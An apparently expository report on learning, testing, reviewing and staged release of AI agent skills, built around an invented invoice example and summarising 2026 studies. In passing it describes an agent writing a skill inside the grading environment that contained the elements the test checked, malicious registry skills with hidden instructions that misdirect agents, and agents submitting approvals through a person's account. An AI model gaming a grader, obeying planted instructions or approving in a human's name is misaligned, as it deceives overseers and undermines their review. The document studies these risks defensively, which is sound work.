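For banking, the last two columns compare tasks that the teacher passed in all four trials with tasks it never passed. For EnterpriseOps-Gym, they compare the teacher's passes and failures. The AppWorld comparison is closer to office work because its tasks come in sets of three that share a scenario but use different values, much as two duplicate-invoice tickets follow the same procedure for different suppliers. When a skill cited the teacher's run on one version, the cheaper models improved on that version but hardly at all on the others. They already scored well on AppWorld without skills, which left little room for improvement, and the researchers call these breakdowns exploratory. Even so, the result is discouraging for a company whose tickets never repeat exactly.

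The strongest evidence of transfer to new cases comes from a smaller test with simulated household chores. A small model, Qwen3-8B, learned skills from its own runs and then worked in rooms it had not seen. The skills raised its success rate from 42.8 to 75.4 per cent when the prompt contained one fixed example, usually of a different kind of chore, but only from 74.6 to 82.8 per cent when the prompt already showed a solved chore of the right kind. In an earlier office-administration test on 152 tasks that were not used to compile the skills, only four comparisons showed a clear gain, of 3.9 to 5.3 points.

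The gains in the main experiment are also hard to interpret because the agents with skills had a longer prompt and an extra tool. The banking skills included the names of hidden tools that agents would otherwise have had to find in a knowledge base, so part of the gain may have come from those names rather than the procedure.

Skills also caused some failures. In each EnterpriseOps-Gym comparison, they turned 14 to 32 tasks from passes into failures and 73 to 94 from failures into passes, judged by the majority of three trials. One AppWorld failure began with two nearly identical tasks, one about songs the user had "liked and downloaded" and the other about songs "liked or downloaded". The compiler kept only one of the two rules.

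### Deciding which part of a run deserves the credit

Zep learns procedure steps only from attempts that succeeded as a whole. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name that instead divides a run into subtasks, each with one goal, one main source of evidence about success, and at most one related skill. A new subtask begins only when one of these changes. The system then attributes each subtask's result to a cause, and that cause determines whether the library may change.

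| Result of the subtask | Permitted change |
|---|---|
| The agent succeeded without looking at a skill | Create a skill |
| The agent looked at a skill but succeeded without its help | Create a skill |
| The agent succeeded by using a skill and adding a discovery of its own | Edit that skill or create another |
| The subtask failed because of the skill, the agent or the environment | None |
| The evidence does not settle whether it succeeded | None |

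Even after a successful run, SkillsVote changes nothing unless the agent discovered something reusable. In one example, an agent set up an Apache web server, and SkillsVote created a skill from the parts that worked. A second agent followed the skill but found that the usual command for starting the server was unavailable, so it used another. SkillsVote added that alternative to the skill. A third agent then used the skill for a different job, publishing files from a code repository.

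These rules protect the library from lessons based on lucky runs or broken test machines. But they also mean that when a faulty skill causes a failure, it isn't corrected until some agent finds a way around the fault and succeeds. A business would need a separate rule to suspend the skill in the meantime.

SkillsVote is also weaker than Zep on independence. It reopens the session of the agent that did the work and has it divide up the run and assign the causes. The agent still has the full context, which helps it explain what happened, but it is assessing its own work. When SkillsVote learns during a series of tasks, the agent receives only the number of final tests that passed and failed, so its verdict on a particular subtask may rest largely on its own judgement.

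Liu and colleagues ran SkillsVote on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 731 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The skill library started empty and grew as the agent worked. They compared SkillsVote with a simpler system that turned completed runs into skills without assigning causes first. The table gives each system's gain in percentage points over the same agent without skills.

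| Model | SkillsVote, Terminal-Bench | Simpler system, Terminal-Bench | SkillsVote, SWE-Bench Pro | Simpler system, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.7 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +1.1 | −4.1 | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.9 | −1.0 | +1.2 | −2.6 |

SkillsVote never lowered the overall score, whereas the simpler system lowered it three times out of six. This result is the best argument for assigning causes before changing a library. The gains are small, though. The agents attempted each SWE-Bench Pro task only once, so a gain of 1.2 points represents about nine tasks. And on the 30 hardest Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 40.7 to 34.0 per cent with SkillsVote.

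SkillsVote built a library from 48 earlier tasks and then froze it. This library did better on Terminal-Bench, raising the three models' scores by 7.8, 5.8 and 1.4 points. Because the tasks were new, this is more direct evidence of transfer than Zep's main experiment. The results also depend on retrieval, since SkillsVote selects a few skills before each task and hides the rest. Even with this selection, a frozen library of about 10,000 public skills, chosen for quality, raised the score in three of six comparisons and lowered it in the other three.

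### The skill record

Producing candidate skills is easy. In *SkillWiki*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used their skill management system to turn 25 traces into 24 candidates. The full set of 125 items, which also included documents, scripts and other sources, yielded 99 candidates, all of which entered the managed repository. The test did not measure whether the skills helped agents with later work. A reviewer facing that many candidates needs a standard record for each.

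Published systems emphasise different parts of such a record. Zep's record covers when to use the skill, when not to, and how to carry it out, with citations. SkillWiki adds the skill's lifecycle state, how to evaluate it and where it came from. NVIDIA publishes a "skill card" with each of its verified skills, giving the owner, licence, dependencies, known limitations and verification status. The record below combines the fields a business would need, filled in for the invented skill.

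| Field | Entry for the invented skill | Who or what can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Resolve tickets about two invoices that may charge for the same purchase | Traces |
| When not to use it | Credit notes, part deliveries, regular charges such as rent, or an invoice that the company has already paid | Mainly accounts-payable staff |
| Preconditions | The ticket names the supplier, and the agent can open both invoices and the purchase order | Traces |
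| Steps | (1) Open the account of the supplier named on the ticket. (2) Compare the invoice numbers, dates, amounts and purchase orders. (3) If all match, put the later copy on hold. (4) Reopen it to confirm the hold. (5) Leave a note for the clerk. | Traces |
| Stop conditions | Finish when one copy is on hold and the other is payable. Stop and ask a clerk if any detail differs, including the bank account. | Traces and staff |
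| Tools and permissions | Read invoices, orders and delivery records; place a hold. No payments, deletions or changes to supplier details. | Traces show what the agent used; the system owner grants access |
| Dependencies | Version 3 of the accounting software's invoice interface; a supplier field on the ticket form | Traces and IT staff |
| Evidence | Two attempt families with three traces, one of them a failure; a clerk and the payment ledger confirmed both successes | The compiler |
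| Owner | The accounts-payable manager | The company |
| Version and state | 0.1, candidate, not yet tested | The skill library |

Traces are a poor source for the "when not to use it" field. Neither invented ticket involved a credit note, so the Reflector had no event from which to infer that credit notes should be excluded. Zep's service allows empty fields and omits them from the version that agents read, so an agent couldn't tell whether the skill has no exceptions or nobody has looked for any. Someone who knows the work should fill in this field before testing begins. NVIDIA's approach is a reasonable model, since software can generate all the required fields of a skill card and people then verify them.

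Zep gives reviewers the full record, with the evidence marked beside each cited field, and gives agents a SKILL.md package without the citations. If someone deletes a source trace, for instance because it contains personal data, the service immediately withdraws every skill that cites the trace and schedules a repair.

### Holding the candidate in staging

Zep's search function does not return candidates to agents, but by default Zep admits candidates automatically once they pass its checks. The invented company keeps its candidates in a separate folder that only the test system can read. NVIDIA cryptographically signs its published skills, and the signature covers every file in each skill's folder, so users can detect any later change. The invented company could sign candidates the same way to show that the version it approves is the version it tested.

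The invented candidate still has a mistake in step 3, where the agent is supposed to hold the later copy. The Curator would mark that claim as supported, because the agent did so in both successful tickets. But in both tickets the later copy was also the one no manager had approved. The correct rule is to hold the unapproved copy, whichever arrived first. Both rules fit all three traces, including the failure, so further checking against the same evidence can't show which is right. The company needs to try the skill on a ticket where the manager approved the later copy.

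## Testing a candidate skill before it is admitted

An approver should admit a candidate skill only if agents do better work with it than without it. To find out, a tester runs the same tasks with and without the skill and calculates its gain, which is the difference in success rates.

For the comparison to be fair, every run should start in a fresh session, because an agent that has just finished a ticket still has the answer in its context. Both sets of runs should also use the same model, tools and time limit. The tasks should not be ones used to write the skill, because the skill might contain their answers. Whoever wrote the skill, whether an agent or a person, should have no control over the verifier that scores the runs.

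The invented company starts with the case missing from its traces, a ticket on which the manager approved the later copy of the invoice. It sets up this case in a test version of the accounting software, and a short program checks which copy ends up on hold. The agent follows version 0.1 of the skill, holds the approved copy and fails. In version 0.2, the company rewrites step 3 so that the agent holds the copy no manager has approved, or asks a clerk when managers have approved both copies or neither. Because the company used this ticket to revise the skill, it needs new tickets to measure the gain.

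### What happens when an agent writes a skill in one go

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, office work and software engineering. Each task runs in a fresh container (an isolated copy of a computing environment) and has a test program that returns pass or fail. The agent attempts each task three times with human-curated skills and three times without. The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to find them as it would in normal use. Automated checks reject a skill that contains expected outputs or commands copied from the reference solution.

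Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent across 18 combinations of model and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). Every combination improved, but by between 4.1 and 25.7 points, so a company should test a skill on the agent that will use it. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the skills. Some of those skills prescribed an elaborate method when the agent already had a simpler one that worked.

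The researchers also tested skills that agents wrote for themselves, using three of the combinations. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote a skill, with instructions not to solve the task directly. In a new session, the agent then attempted the task with only that skill.

| Skills available | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
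| None | 43.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Self-generated | 34.9% (−8.1 points) | 35.5% (−11.3) | 24.5% (−11.5) |
| Curated | 61.2% (+18.2) | 66.5% (+19.7) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

These figures come from the current version of SkillsBench. An earlier version, which Jiang and colleagues cite, reported an average loss of 1.3 points for self-generated skills, with an improvement in only one of five configurations. The two versions tested different sets of configurations, so the larger losses in the current one don't mean that agents have become worse at writing skills.

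Bad instructions explain only part of the losses. Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs with extreme results. In ten of the twelve that used Codex or Gemini CLI, the agent never looked at the generated skill. In the Claude Code runs, the agent had to write the skill and solve the task in a single trial, and on one task, writing the skill used up the trial before the agent produced the required file.

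When agents did use the skills, they tended to trust them. One skill wrongly listed a 3D scan's coordinates as being in millimetres, and the agent reported a mass that was off by a factor of about a thousand. The verifier was open to dispute, though, since the maintainers changed it ten days later to accept the millimetre reading as well. The clearest success for a self-generated skill was also misleading, because the agent had written the skill inside the grading environment and included the page elements that the test would check.

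SkillsBench's self-generated skills also differ from learned skills because the agent wrote them before doing the task, when it had no successful run to learn from. The results are good evidence against releasing, untested, a procedure the model wrote without first doing the task, but weaker evidence about skills drafted from verified traces.

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) found a similar pattern in investment management. Curated skills raised the average score by 16.2 points on a 100-point scale. Self-generated skills raised it by 0.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.2 to 1.1) while using far more tokens. Here too, the agent wrote its skills just before using them. The curated packages included calculation tools that agents without skills lacked, so the 16.2-point gain reflects both the tools and the instructions.

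### Repeated testing and revision

Later systems obtained much better results by running a skill, studying its failures and revising it. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, published in October, describe an optimising agent that works in rounds:

1. It runs training tasks with the current skill and reads the traces to find out why attempts failed.
2. It writes one or two revisions. For each, it predicts what will improve and states a result that would prove the prediction wrong.
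3. It runs validation tasks with each revision.
4. A reviewer with a fresh context compares the versions and the evidence. It rejects a revision that changes nothing of substance or that agents never loaded.
5. The optimising agent chooses a version to develop further, or stops.

In one example, an agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene. All 60 individual parts passed the test, but a file that combined several parts failed. The optimising agent traced the fault to how the export grouped parts and calculated their positions. It added a script and predicted that the combined files would pass. The starting skill failed all five test trials, and the revised one passed all five.

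Tao and colleagues compared the method with others on 83 SkillsBench tasks, using the same model and harness throughout.

| Source of the skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% |
| Agent's own, written in one go | 42.9% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ | 60.7% |

The same model wrote both the skills that scored 42.9 per cent and those that scored 60.7 per cent, so the difference comes from the process. More revisions also raised the pass rate, from 47.5 per cent with one to 82.5 per cent with eight, on a subset of tasks where the method already worked well.

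A company would find parts of this process hard to copy. The optimising agent could read the test code and reference solutions for its training tasks, but few accounts departments have a reference solution for every ticket. The method also needs a reliable automatic verifier. Skill∞ did worse in finance than its overall average suggests, scoring 26.7 per cent, against 28.9 per cent with no skill and 37.8 per cent with human-curated skills. Nine finance tasks are too few to be conclusive, but a skill meant for invoices would still need testing on invoices, whatever the overall average.

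*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system closer to learned skills, because its agent attempts a task and then writes the skill from that run. If the skill includes code with tests, the system won't register it until those tests pass. Other skills get weaker checks, such as a trial run in an isolated environment. When a check fails, the agent reads the error, repairs the skill and tries again.

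Across 75 SkillsBench tasks, the agent scored 46.95 per cent without skills, 53.42 per cent with skills it produced itself and 59.67 per cent with human-written ones. It produced usable skills for only 47 of the tasks, on which it scored 85.24 per cent with its own skills and 81.17 per cent with human-written ones. The published averages imply that on the other 28 tasks it scored zero without skills but about 24 per cent with human-written ones. Learning from its own successes made the agent more reliable at tasks it could sometimes do already, while human-written skills also helped it with tasks it had never managed.

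However, two of the conditions for a fair test are missing. The agent writes the tests bundled with its skills, so it can build the same misunderstanding into both. Lin and colleagues also tested each skill on the task that had produced it, so the 85.24 per cent measures how well an agent repeats a known job. That is less useful to a company whose tickets keep changing.

### Why most public skills showed no gain

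*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public software engineering skills. For each skill, a language model wrote ten programming tasks that the skill should help with, and tests to check the results. Four combinations of agent and model attempted every task once with the skill and once without. The average share of tests passed rose from 76.6 per cent without the skills to 76.9 per cent with them.

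Of the 98 skills, 92 had no statistically significant effect, four helped, and two did harm. The most useful skill raised the score by 17.7 points by leading agents to use a software library that the task expected and that they often left out. The most harmful one lowered the score by 17.0 points because agents copied its templates even where these contradicted the task's instructions. Results also depended on the harness, the software around the model. When the same model ran in a different harness, 40 skills changed from helpful to harmful or the reverse.

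The six significant results need some caution, because about five of 98 useless skills would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The best skill probably has a real effect, since it helped in all four combinations and on nine of its ten tasks. Skills with no significant effect may still have a small one, because ten tasks are too few to detect it.

Han and colleagues found an average gain of 0.3 points, far below SkillsBench's 16.6, but the two studies selected their material differently. SkillsBench used unusually good skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on its own quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills generally. Its reviewers also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Its average therefore reflects what good skills can do on suitable tasks, while Han and colleagues' average is closer to what a team gains by installing a public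 skill that looks relevant.

There is little reason to admit a candidate skill that produces no measurable gain, since it takes up context and somebody has to maintain it. Zero gain is harder to interpret for an established skill, because the model may have learned to do the work without the skill.

### Admitting a change by the score of the whole library

A skill can pass its own tests and still do harm by displacing a better one. *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the whole library. It divides the tasks into three sets: a training set that agents learn from, a selection set that the system uses to decide which changes to keep, and a test set reserved for the final result.

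After each batch of training tasks, the system proposes changes to the library. It accepts them only if the changed library has a higher average score on the selection set than the current one. On a spreadsheet benchmark, an agent scored 44.3 per cent with no skills and 56.5 per cent with the full system. When the researchers removed this rule and accepted every change, the score fell to 42.5 per cent, slightly below the score with no skills.

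Using the same selection set after every batch is a weakness, because the system accepts any improvement, however small, and scores vary by chance from run to run. If a system tried 20 changes with no real effect and admitted each one that beat the best score so far, it would admit two or three by chance, and the recorded score would rise each time. The library gradually fits the peculiarities of the selection set, a problem called overfitting.

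The separate test set protects the published result, since overfitting would lower the score there, but it doesn't stop useless changes from being admitted. A company could require a minimum improvement, regularly replace some of the selection tasks, and keep a final set that it uses only once per release. It should also test important skills individually, because Hu and colleagues allow up to five new skills and three edits in one step, so a harmful change can be admitted with several good ones.

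### When a model judges the results

A program can check whether an invoice is on hold, but not whether a note to a clerk is clear. Teams often use a second language model to judge qualities like clarity, so that model's mistakes affect which skills agents receive.

*EvoSpatial* (2026), which describes agents that learn spatial reasoning skills, reports error rates for such a judge. The judge agreed with people on 84 per cent of the skill cases. It accepted 9 per cent of the skill uses it should have rejected as unsupported. When given the same case again, it repeated its verdict 90 per cent of the time.

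The effect of accepting 9 per cent of bad cases depends on how many candidates are bad. Suppose agents submit 100 skills and only ten of them help. A judge that accepts nine of the ten good skills and 9 per cent of the 90 bad ones will admit about eight bad skills, so almost half of the new library would be useless or harmful.

Resubmission makes this worse. If an agent kept rewording a bad skill, and each version had an independent 9 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of ten versions would be accepted is 61 per cent. Verdicts on similar texts are probably not independent, so the true figure should be lower. A candidate's record should still show how many earlier versions the judge rejected.

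According to *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026), a judge without a reference answer can evaluate work only about as well as it can do the work itself. A judge built on the same model as the agent will therefore struggle with tasks that the model can't do unaided, which are the tasks where a skill is most valuable. Robotics has a similar problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 13 models that judged whether a robot had succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The paper adds that studies in the field rarely state how often their judges are wrong.

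A team should therefore test the judge before relying on it, using results that people have already marked, including some deliberately bad ones. It also helps to give the judge the correct answer and leave it less to decide. At the invented company, a program checks the hold and the supplier's account, and a model judges only the note.

### How many runs the invoice skill needs

Suppose the invented agent resolves 60 per cent of duplicate-invoice tickets without the skill, and the company hopes for 70 per cent with it. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. It also accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference when none exists. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs, n, needed in each arm, with the skill and without:

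n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.70 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. The result is about 356 runs per arm, or 712 in total, and detecting a larger gain would take far fewer.

| Success without the skill | Success with the skill | Runs needed in each arm |
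|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 1,471 |
| 60% | 70% | 356 |
| 60% | 80% | 82 |
| 60% | 90% | 32 |

The formula treats every run as independent, so the company should use as many different tickets as it can. Running one ticket 356 times would show how consistently the agent handles that ticket, but almost nothing about the others.

The company can reduce the number of runs needed by running each ticket with and without the skill and comparing the two results. If the skill turns 15 of every 100 tickets from failures into successes and 5 from successes into failures, the gain is still 10 points. About 155 tickets, or 310 runs, would then be enough. The reduction disappears if results on the same ticket vary as much as results on different tickets.

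Many teams will manage only 20 runs in each arm. In the invented company's test of version 0.2, the agent resolves 12 of 20 tickets without the skill and 14 of 20 with it. The measured gain is 10 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −19 to +39, so the skill could be excellent or harmful. Even if the true gain is 10 points, a test of this size would detect it only about one time in ten. With 12 successes in one arm, the other would need at least 19 for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a common method for small samples.

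Small tests also often miss rare faults. If a skill causes a serious error in one use in fifty, 20 runs will miss it about two times in three. Twenty perfect runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent.

Twenty runs are still worth doing because they can expose a skill that fails most of the time, that agents never load or that relies on a tool they don't have. The invented company may also learn more from reading the six failed traces than from the success rate. A single forbidden action, such as an attempt to change bank details, is enough to reject the skill, whatever its success rate. But the company can't claim from twenty runs that the skill improves results. If it wants to go ahead, it should admit the skill only under close supervision and keep recording successes and failures.

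### Testing when the skill should stop

An average success rate reveals little about rare situations, so testers need to create them. A skill's boundary can be too broad, so that agents use the skill where it doesn't work, or too narrow, so that they miss a method that would have worked (*Skill-V*, 2026). *Skill-Use*, a benchmark described in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), tests whether agents load a skill when they should, follow its steps and respect its limits.

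Testers need to check separately whether an agent loads a skill and whether it stops in time when it meets an obstacle, because these depend on different parts of the skill. Loading depends mainly on the description, so a tester should install the skill normally, among others, and let the agent choose. Han and colleagues told their agents to load each skill, which is a good way to measure the instructions but can't reveal a misleading description. Stopping in time depends on the steps, so the tester has to let the agent start work before it meets the obstacle.

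The invented company writes these cases from the "when not to use it" and "stop conditions" fields of the skill record.

| Invented test ticket | Correct behaviour | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A credit note for the same amount as an invoice | Don't use the skill | The description is too broad |
| Two monthly rent invoices for the same amount | Don't use the skill | The description is too broad |
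| Matching invoices with different bank accounts | Stop and ask a clerk | The agent may be overlooking fraud |
| Managers have approved both copies | Stop and ask a clerk | The agent is guessing which copy to hold |
| The company has already paid one copy | Stop and ask a clerk | The agent doesn't check for payment |
| The software reports a hold but doesn't place it | Report that the hold failed | The agent trusts the message without checking |
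| An ordinary duplicate with one approved copy | Hold the other copy | The skill is too cautious |

The last case is necessary because an agent that sent every ticket to a clerk would pass every test of whether it stops. The company runs each ticket ten times, since an agent may stop on one attempt and carry on in the next. It sets the standard by how much harm a mistake could do, so one missed change of bank account fails the candidate, but an occasional unnecessary question to a clerk is acceptable.

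In the invented example, the agent stops on every ticket where it should, but it wrongly loads the skill in three of the ten runs on the rent invoices. The skill's description, "two invoices that look alike", also fits rent invoices. In version 0.3, the company changes the description to "two invoices that may charge for the same purchase; not for rent or other regular charges". It then repeats all the tests, because a narrower description could stop agents from loading the skill when they need it. Version 0.3 passes the rent test in all ten runs, and the agent again resolves 14 of the 20 ordinary tickets.

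## Approving a skill and releasing it in steps

To decide how carefully to review a skill, an approver needs to know what it lets an agent do as well as its test results. An error rate that is tolerable when drafting summaries could be ruinous when paying suppliers. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a proposal for managing skills in software development, would require every skill to include a list of what it can read, write, create or delete. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a longer list that includes running programs, reaching the network, publishing to outside channels and making payments.

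Metere also separates actions by whether the software can undo them without anyone else's help. The software can restore an earlier version of a file, but it can't recall an email or a payment. A hold on an invoice is somewhere in between, because a clerk can lift it in seconds, but if the due date has passed, the supplier is still paid late.

The table lists four levels of approval based on these distinctions. It is a synthesis, and each company would set its own boundaries between levels. If a skill fits several rows, the row furthest down the table determines its approval level.

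| What the skill lets an agent do | Who approves it | How it starts in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Read ordinary business data and draft text for a person | An automatic rule, after tests and a security scan | On a small share of tasks |
| Read confidential data, or make internal changes that staff can reverse | A person who knows the work and did not write the skill | A person approves each change |
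| Run bundled code, use the network or send messages outside the company | That person and a security reviewer | The same, with a fixed list of permitted sites and recipients |
| Move money, delete records, or change permissions or bank details | Both of them and the owner of each system affected | A person approves every action, and this check stays |

In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) recommends setting the level of review before anyone tests the candidate. Otherwise a good score could be used to argue for lighter review.

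The invented invoice skill belongs in the second row because it reads bank details and places holds. The "no payments" restriction in its record can't block a payment, so the accounting software must do so by denying the agent's account permission to make one.

### Anthropic's risk indicators, applied to the invoice skill

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* lists seven things for a reviewer to look for and rates how concerning each one is. The invented skill contains only written instructions. The agent reaches the accounting software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

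| Indicator | Anthropic's rating | Finding for the invented skill |
|---|---|---|
| Bundled scripts | High | None |
| Instructions to ignore safety rules or hide actions from users | High | None |
| References to MCP tools | High | Tools for reading records, placing a hold and leaving a note |
| Network access | High | No web addresses or network commands |
| Passwords or keys in the files | High | None |
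| Access to files outside the skill's folder | Medium | None |
| Instructions to use tools | Medium | The same tools as above |

The one high rating leads the reviewer to notice that the invented accounting system also offers a tool for releasing payments through the same connection. The skill never mentions that tool, but an agent might call it by mistake, so the reviewer confirms that the agent's account can't use it. The ratings help a reviewer decide where to look, but they don't measure possible harm, because placing a hold and releasing a payment would get the same rating if both went through MCP.

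Anthropic's eight-step checklist includes many of the same checks. The reviewer reads every file, runs any scripts in an isolated environment, and searches for hostile instructions, network calls and stored credentials. The reviewer also lists every tool and considers what the tools could do in combination, confirms that links lead where they should, and checks that nothing reads confidential data and then sends it elsewhere. The invented skill needs some thought on this last check, because the agent reads bank details and then writes a note. The note stays inside the accounting software, where the clerk can already see those details, so the skill passes.

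Anthropic also wants authors to supply three to five test queries for each skill, including some that should not trigger it. This requirement is undemanding. The invented skill's fault with rent invoices appeared in three of ten runs, so a single query would have had a 70% chance of missing it.

Security review matters most for skills from outside the company, because instructions hidden in a skill can misdirect the agent that follows it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 collected from two public registries in January 2026, or about one in 630. The registries later removed all of them. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 among 150,108 skills from seven registries, or about one in 375. Both figures are minimums, since people examined only the skills that automated checks had flagged. Neither measures how common malicious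 skills are among those a company's own agents have learned.

Some of the 400 came from registries that already scanned their skills. *After the Party* (2026), a study of another public registry, warns that agreement among scanners does not make them correct. Even a perfect security scan would have passed version 0.1 of the invented skill, because it contained nothing malicious, even though it told agents to hold the wrong invoice.

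### Automatic or human approval

Zep's customers can replace its automatic admission with manual approval. Chalef and colleagues explain that automatic admission is the default because it lets a procedure help on the next run, whereas manual approval would delay it until someone had reviewed it. If the invented company handles 100 duplicate-invoice tickets a week and the skill raises the success rate by ten percentage points, the agent resolves about ten fewer tickets for each week of delay.

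Agents may follow instructions nobody has reviewed or tried. A customer can require test results before admission but has to run the tests itself, because Zep does not run candidate skills. Without that requirement, automatic mode would probably have admitted version 0.1 of the invented skill, because its evidence was in order. Zep lowers a skill's search ranking after verified failures, but by then some suppliers would have been waiting for their money.

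MemClaw, another memory service for agents, has the opposite default. According to MemClaw's *Lifecycle & governance*, a skill distilled from agents' work must pass six automatic gates before it reaches a human reviewer. One gate requires evidence from at least three different agents, and a gate that the software can't evaluate counts as failed. The invented skill came from one agent's runs, so no reviewer would see it. Administrators can skip human review for skills that pass. Until they turn the whole scheme on, agents can see every stored skill.

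Human reviewers can stop looking closely over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories did not rise. The agents' code may have improved over that time, and the study did not directly measure its quality, so habituation is a plausible but unproven explanation.

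Frequent requests for permission make matters worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of the 290 reports it examined to user review, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking. Metere therefore argues for checking a skill thoroughly once and interrupting people only for actions the check did not cover. This helps only if the reviewer has time for the thorough check.

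*Knowledge Activation* proposes replacing many approvals with validators, small programs that check an agent's actions against company rules. Unlike a fixed number of reviewers, validators can keep up with a growing library. At the invented company, a validator could confirm that no manager had approved the invoice on hold. But validators can check actions only against rules that somebody has already written down.

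Combining automatic and human approval is therefore better than relying on either alone. Zep can limit automatic approval to certain kinds of task and require a person to approve any skill that uses certain tools. The invented company requires a person to approve every skill that can place a hold, and automatically approves skills that only read and summarise ordinary records.

An auditor should also test whether human reviewers actually examine what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assurance scheme in which a claim about an agent's level of autonomy fails if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long unbroken runs of approvals. A company could also occasionally submit a candidate skill with a known fault to see whether anyone rejects it.

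### Four working rules

**Agents may write only to staging.** In MemClaw, anything an agent writes waits for review, and only an administrator can put a skill straight into use. The service itself has to enforce these limits. *EvoAgent* (2026) acknowledges that an earlier release enforced confirmation of new skills only in the front end, so a program that bypassed it could presumably have saved a skill without anyone's consent.

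Zep accepts approvals only from an authenticated person, not from an API credential (the key a program uses to sign in). This prevents an agent from approving a skill with the key it uses for its work.

An approval from a person's account is weak evidence that the person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a fintech startup where Manji was the technical lead. Over two weeks, the team merged 263 changes into the main code, excluding those by an automatic updater. Every change had approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 of them (27 per cent), the only such approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. The team intended to work this way, and some of those approvals passed on decisions that Manji had made, but nobody had recorded which ones. This evidence comes from code changes at one small company, but the same thing could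 happen wherever agents use people's accounts. Agents therefore need their own accounts, without the right to approve.

**Zep presents related changes as a group and admits all of them or none.** Suppose the invented company's library contains an older skill that tells agents to hold the later of two invoices. If the approver admitted the new skill but left the old one in place, agents would have two contradictory rules.

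**Users stay on the approved version until someone approves the update.** Claude's publishing process for organisations does this when review is on. After an employee submits a skill, the reviewer sees every file, the result of any security scan and, for an update, what has changed. According to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, the reviewer sees a fixed version, so approval doesn't cover the author's later edits. The reviewer then approves it for everyone or for certain groups, or asks for changes.

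The same product also lets skills spread without this review. Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude* explains that people who receive a skill directly from a colleague automatically get the author's updates the next time they use it. Publishing has three settings, "Requires review", "Open" and "Off". Many organisations start on "Open", including Enterprise customers that have security scanning on and have never chosen a setting. Their employees can publish a skill to the whole organisation once it passes the scan.

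Even under "Requires review", an owner's submissions skip review, although Anthropic's enterprise guidance says authors should not review their own skills. A company that wants two people involved in every release, as in well-run robot programmes, needs its own rule for owners.

### Releasing the invoice skill in stages

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes four levels of trust for each skill. At the "shadow" level, the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At "assist", a person approves each action. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts alone and a person checks a sample, and at "full", people only review the records afterwards. A fixed program may lower a skill's level after a serious failure, but only a person may raise it. This asymmetry is sensible because wrongly lowering a level does much less harm than wrongly raising one. Nobody has tested the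 scheme in a company.

A release can also limit the share of tasks, the users, the tools, the data or the budget. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends starting with 5 to 10 per cent of traffic. Lonkar thinks a small share is enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, but prefers shadow running or human approval for one that changes records. The invented company, which we assume handles 100 tickets a week, combines these methods.

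| Stage | Tickets | What the agent may do | Who or what checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | All, for two weeks (200) | Draft a hold without placing it | A program compares each draft with the final outcome |
| Assisted | 10 a week, for five weeks (50) | Place a hold after a clerk approves it | A clerk checks every ticket |
| Sampled | 50 a week, for four weeks (200) | Place holds alone, on invoices up to €2,000 | A clerk checks one ticket in five; a program checks every hold |
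| Full | All | Place holds alone, on any invoice | A clerk checks one ticket in twenty; a program checks every hold |

The company pins version 0.3 throughout the release, so agents request that exact version. Anthropic warns that if a request to its API doesn't name a version, the agent gets the latest one, so anyone in the workspace who uploads a new version immediately changes what live agents do. If someone edits the invented skill during the release, the edited version becomes a new candidate and starts the process again.

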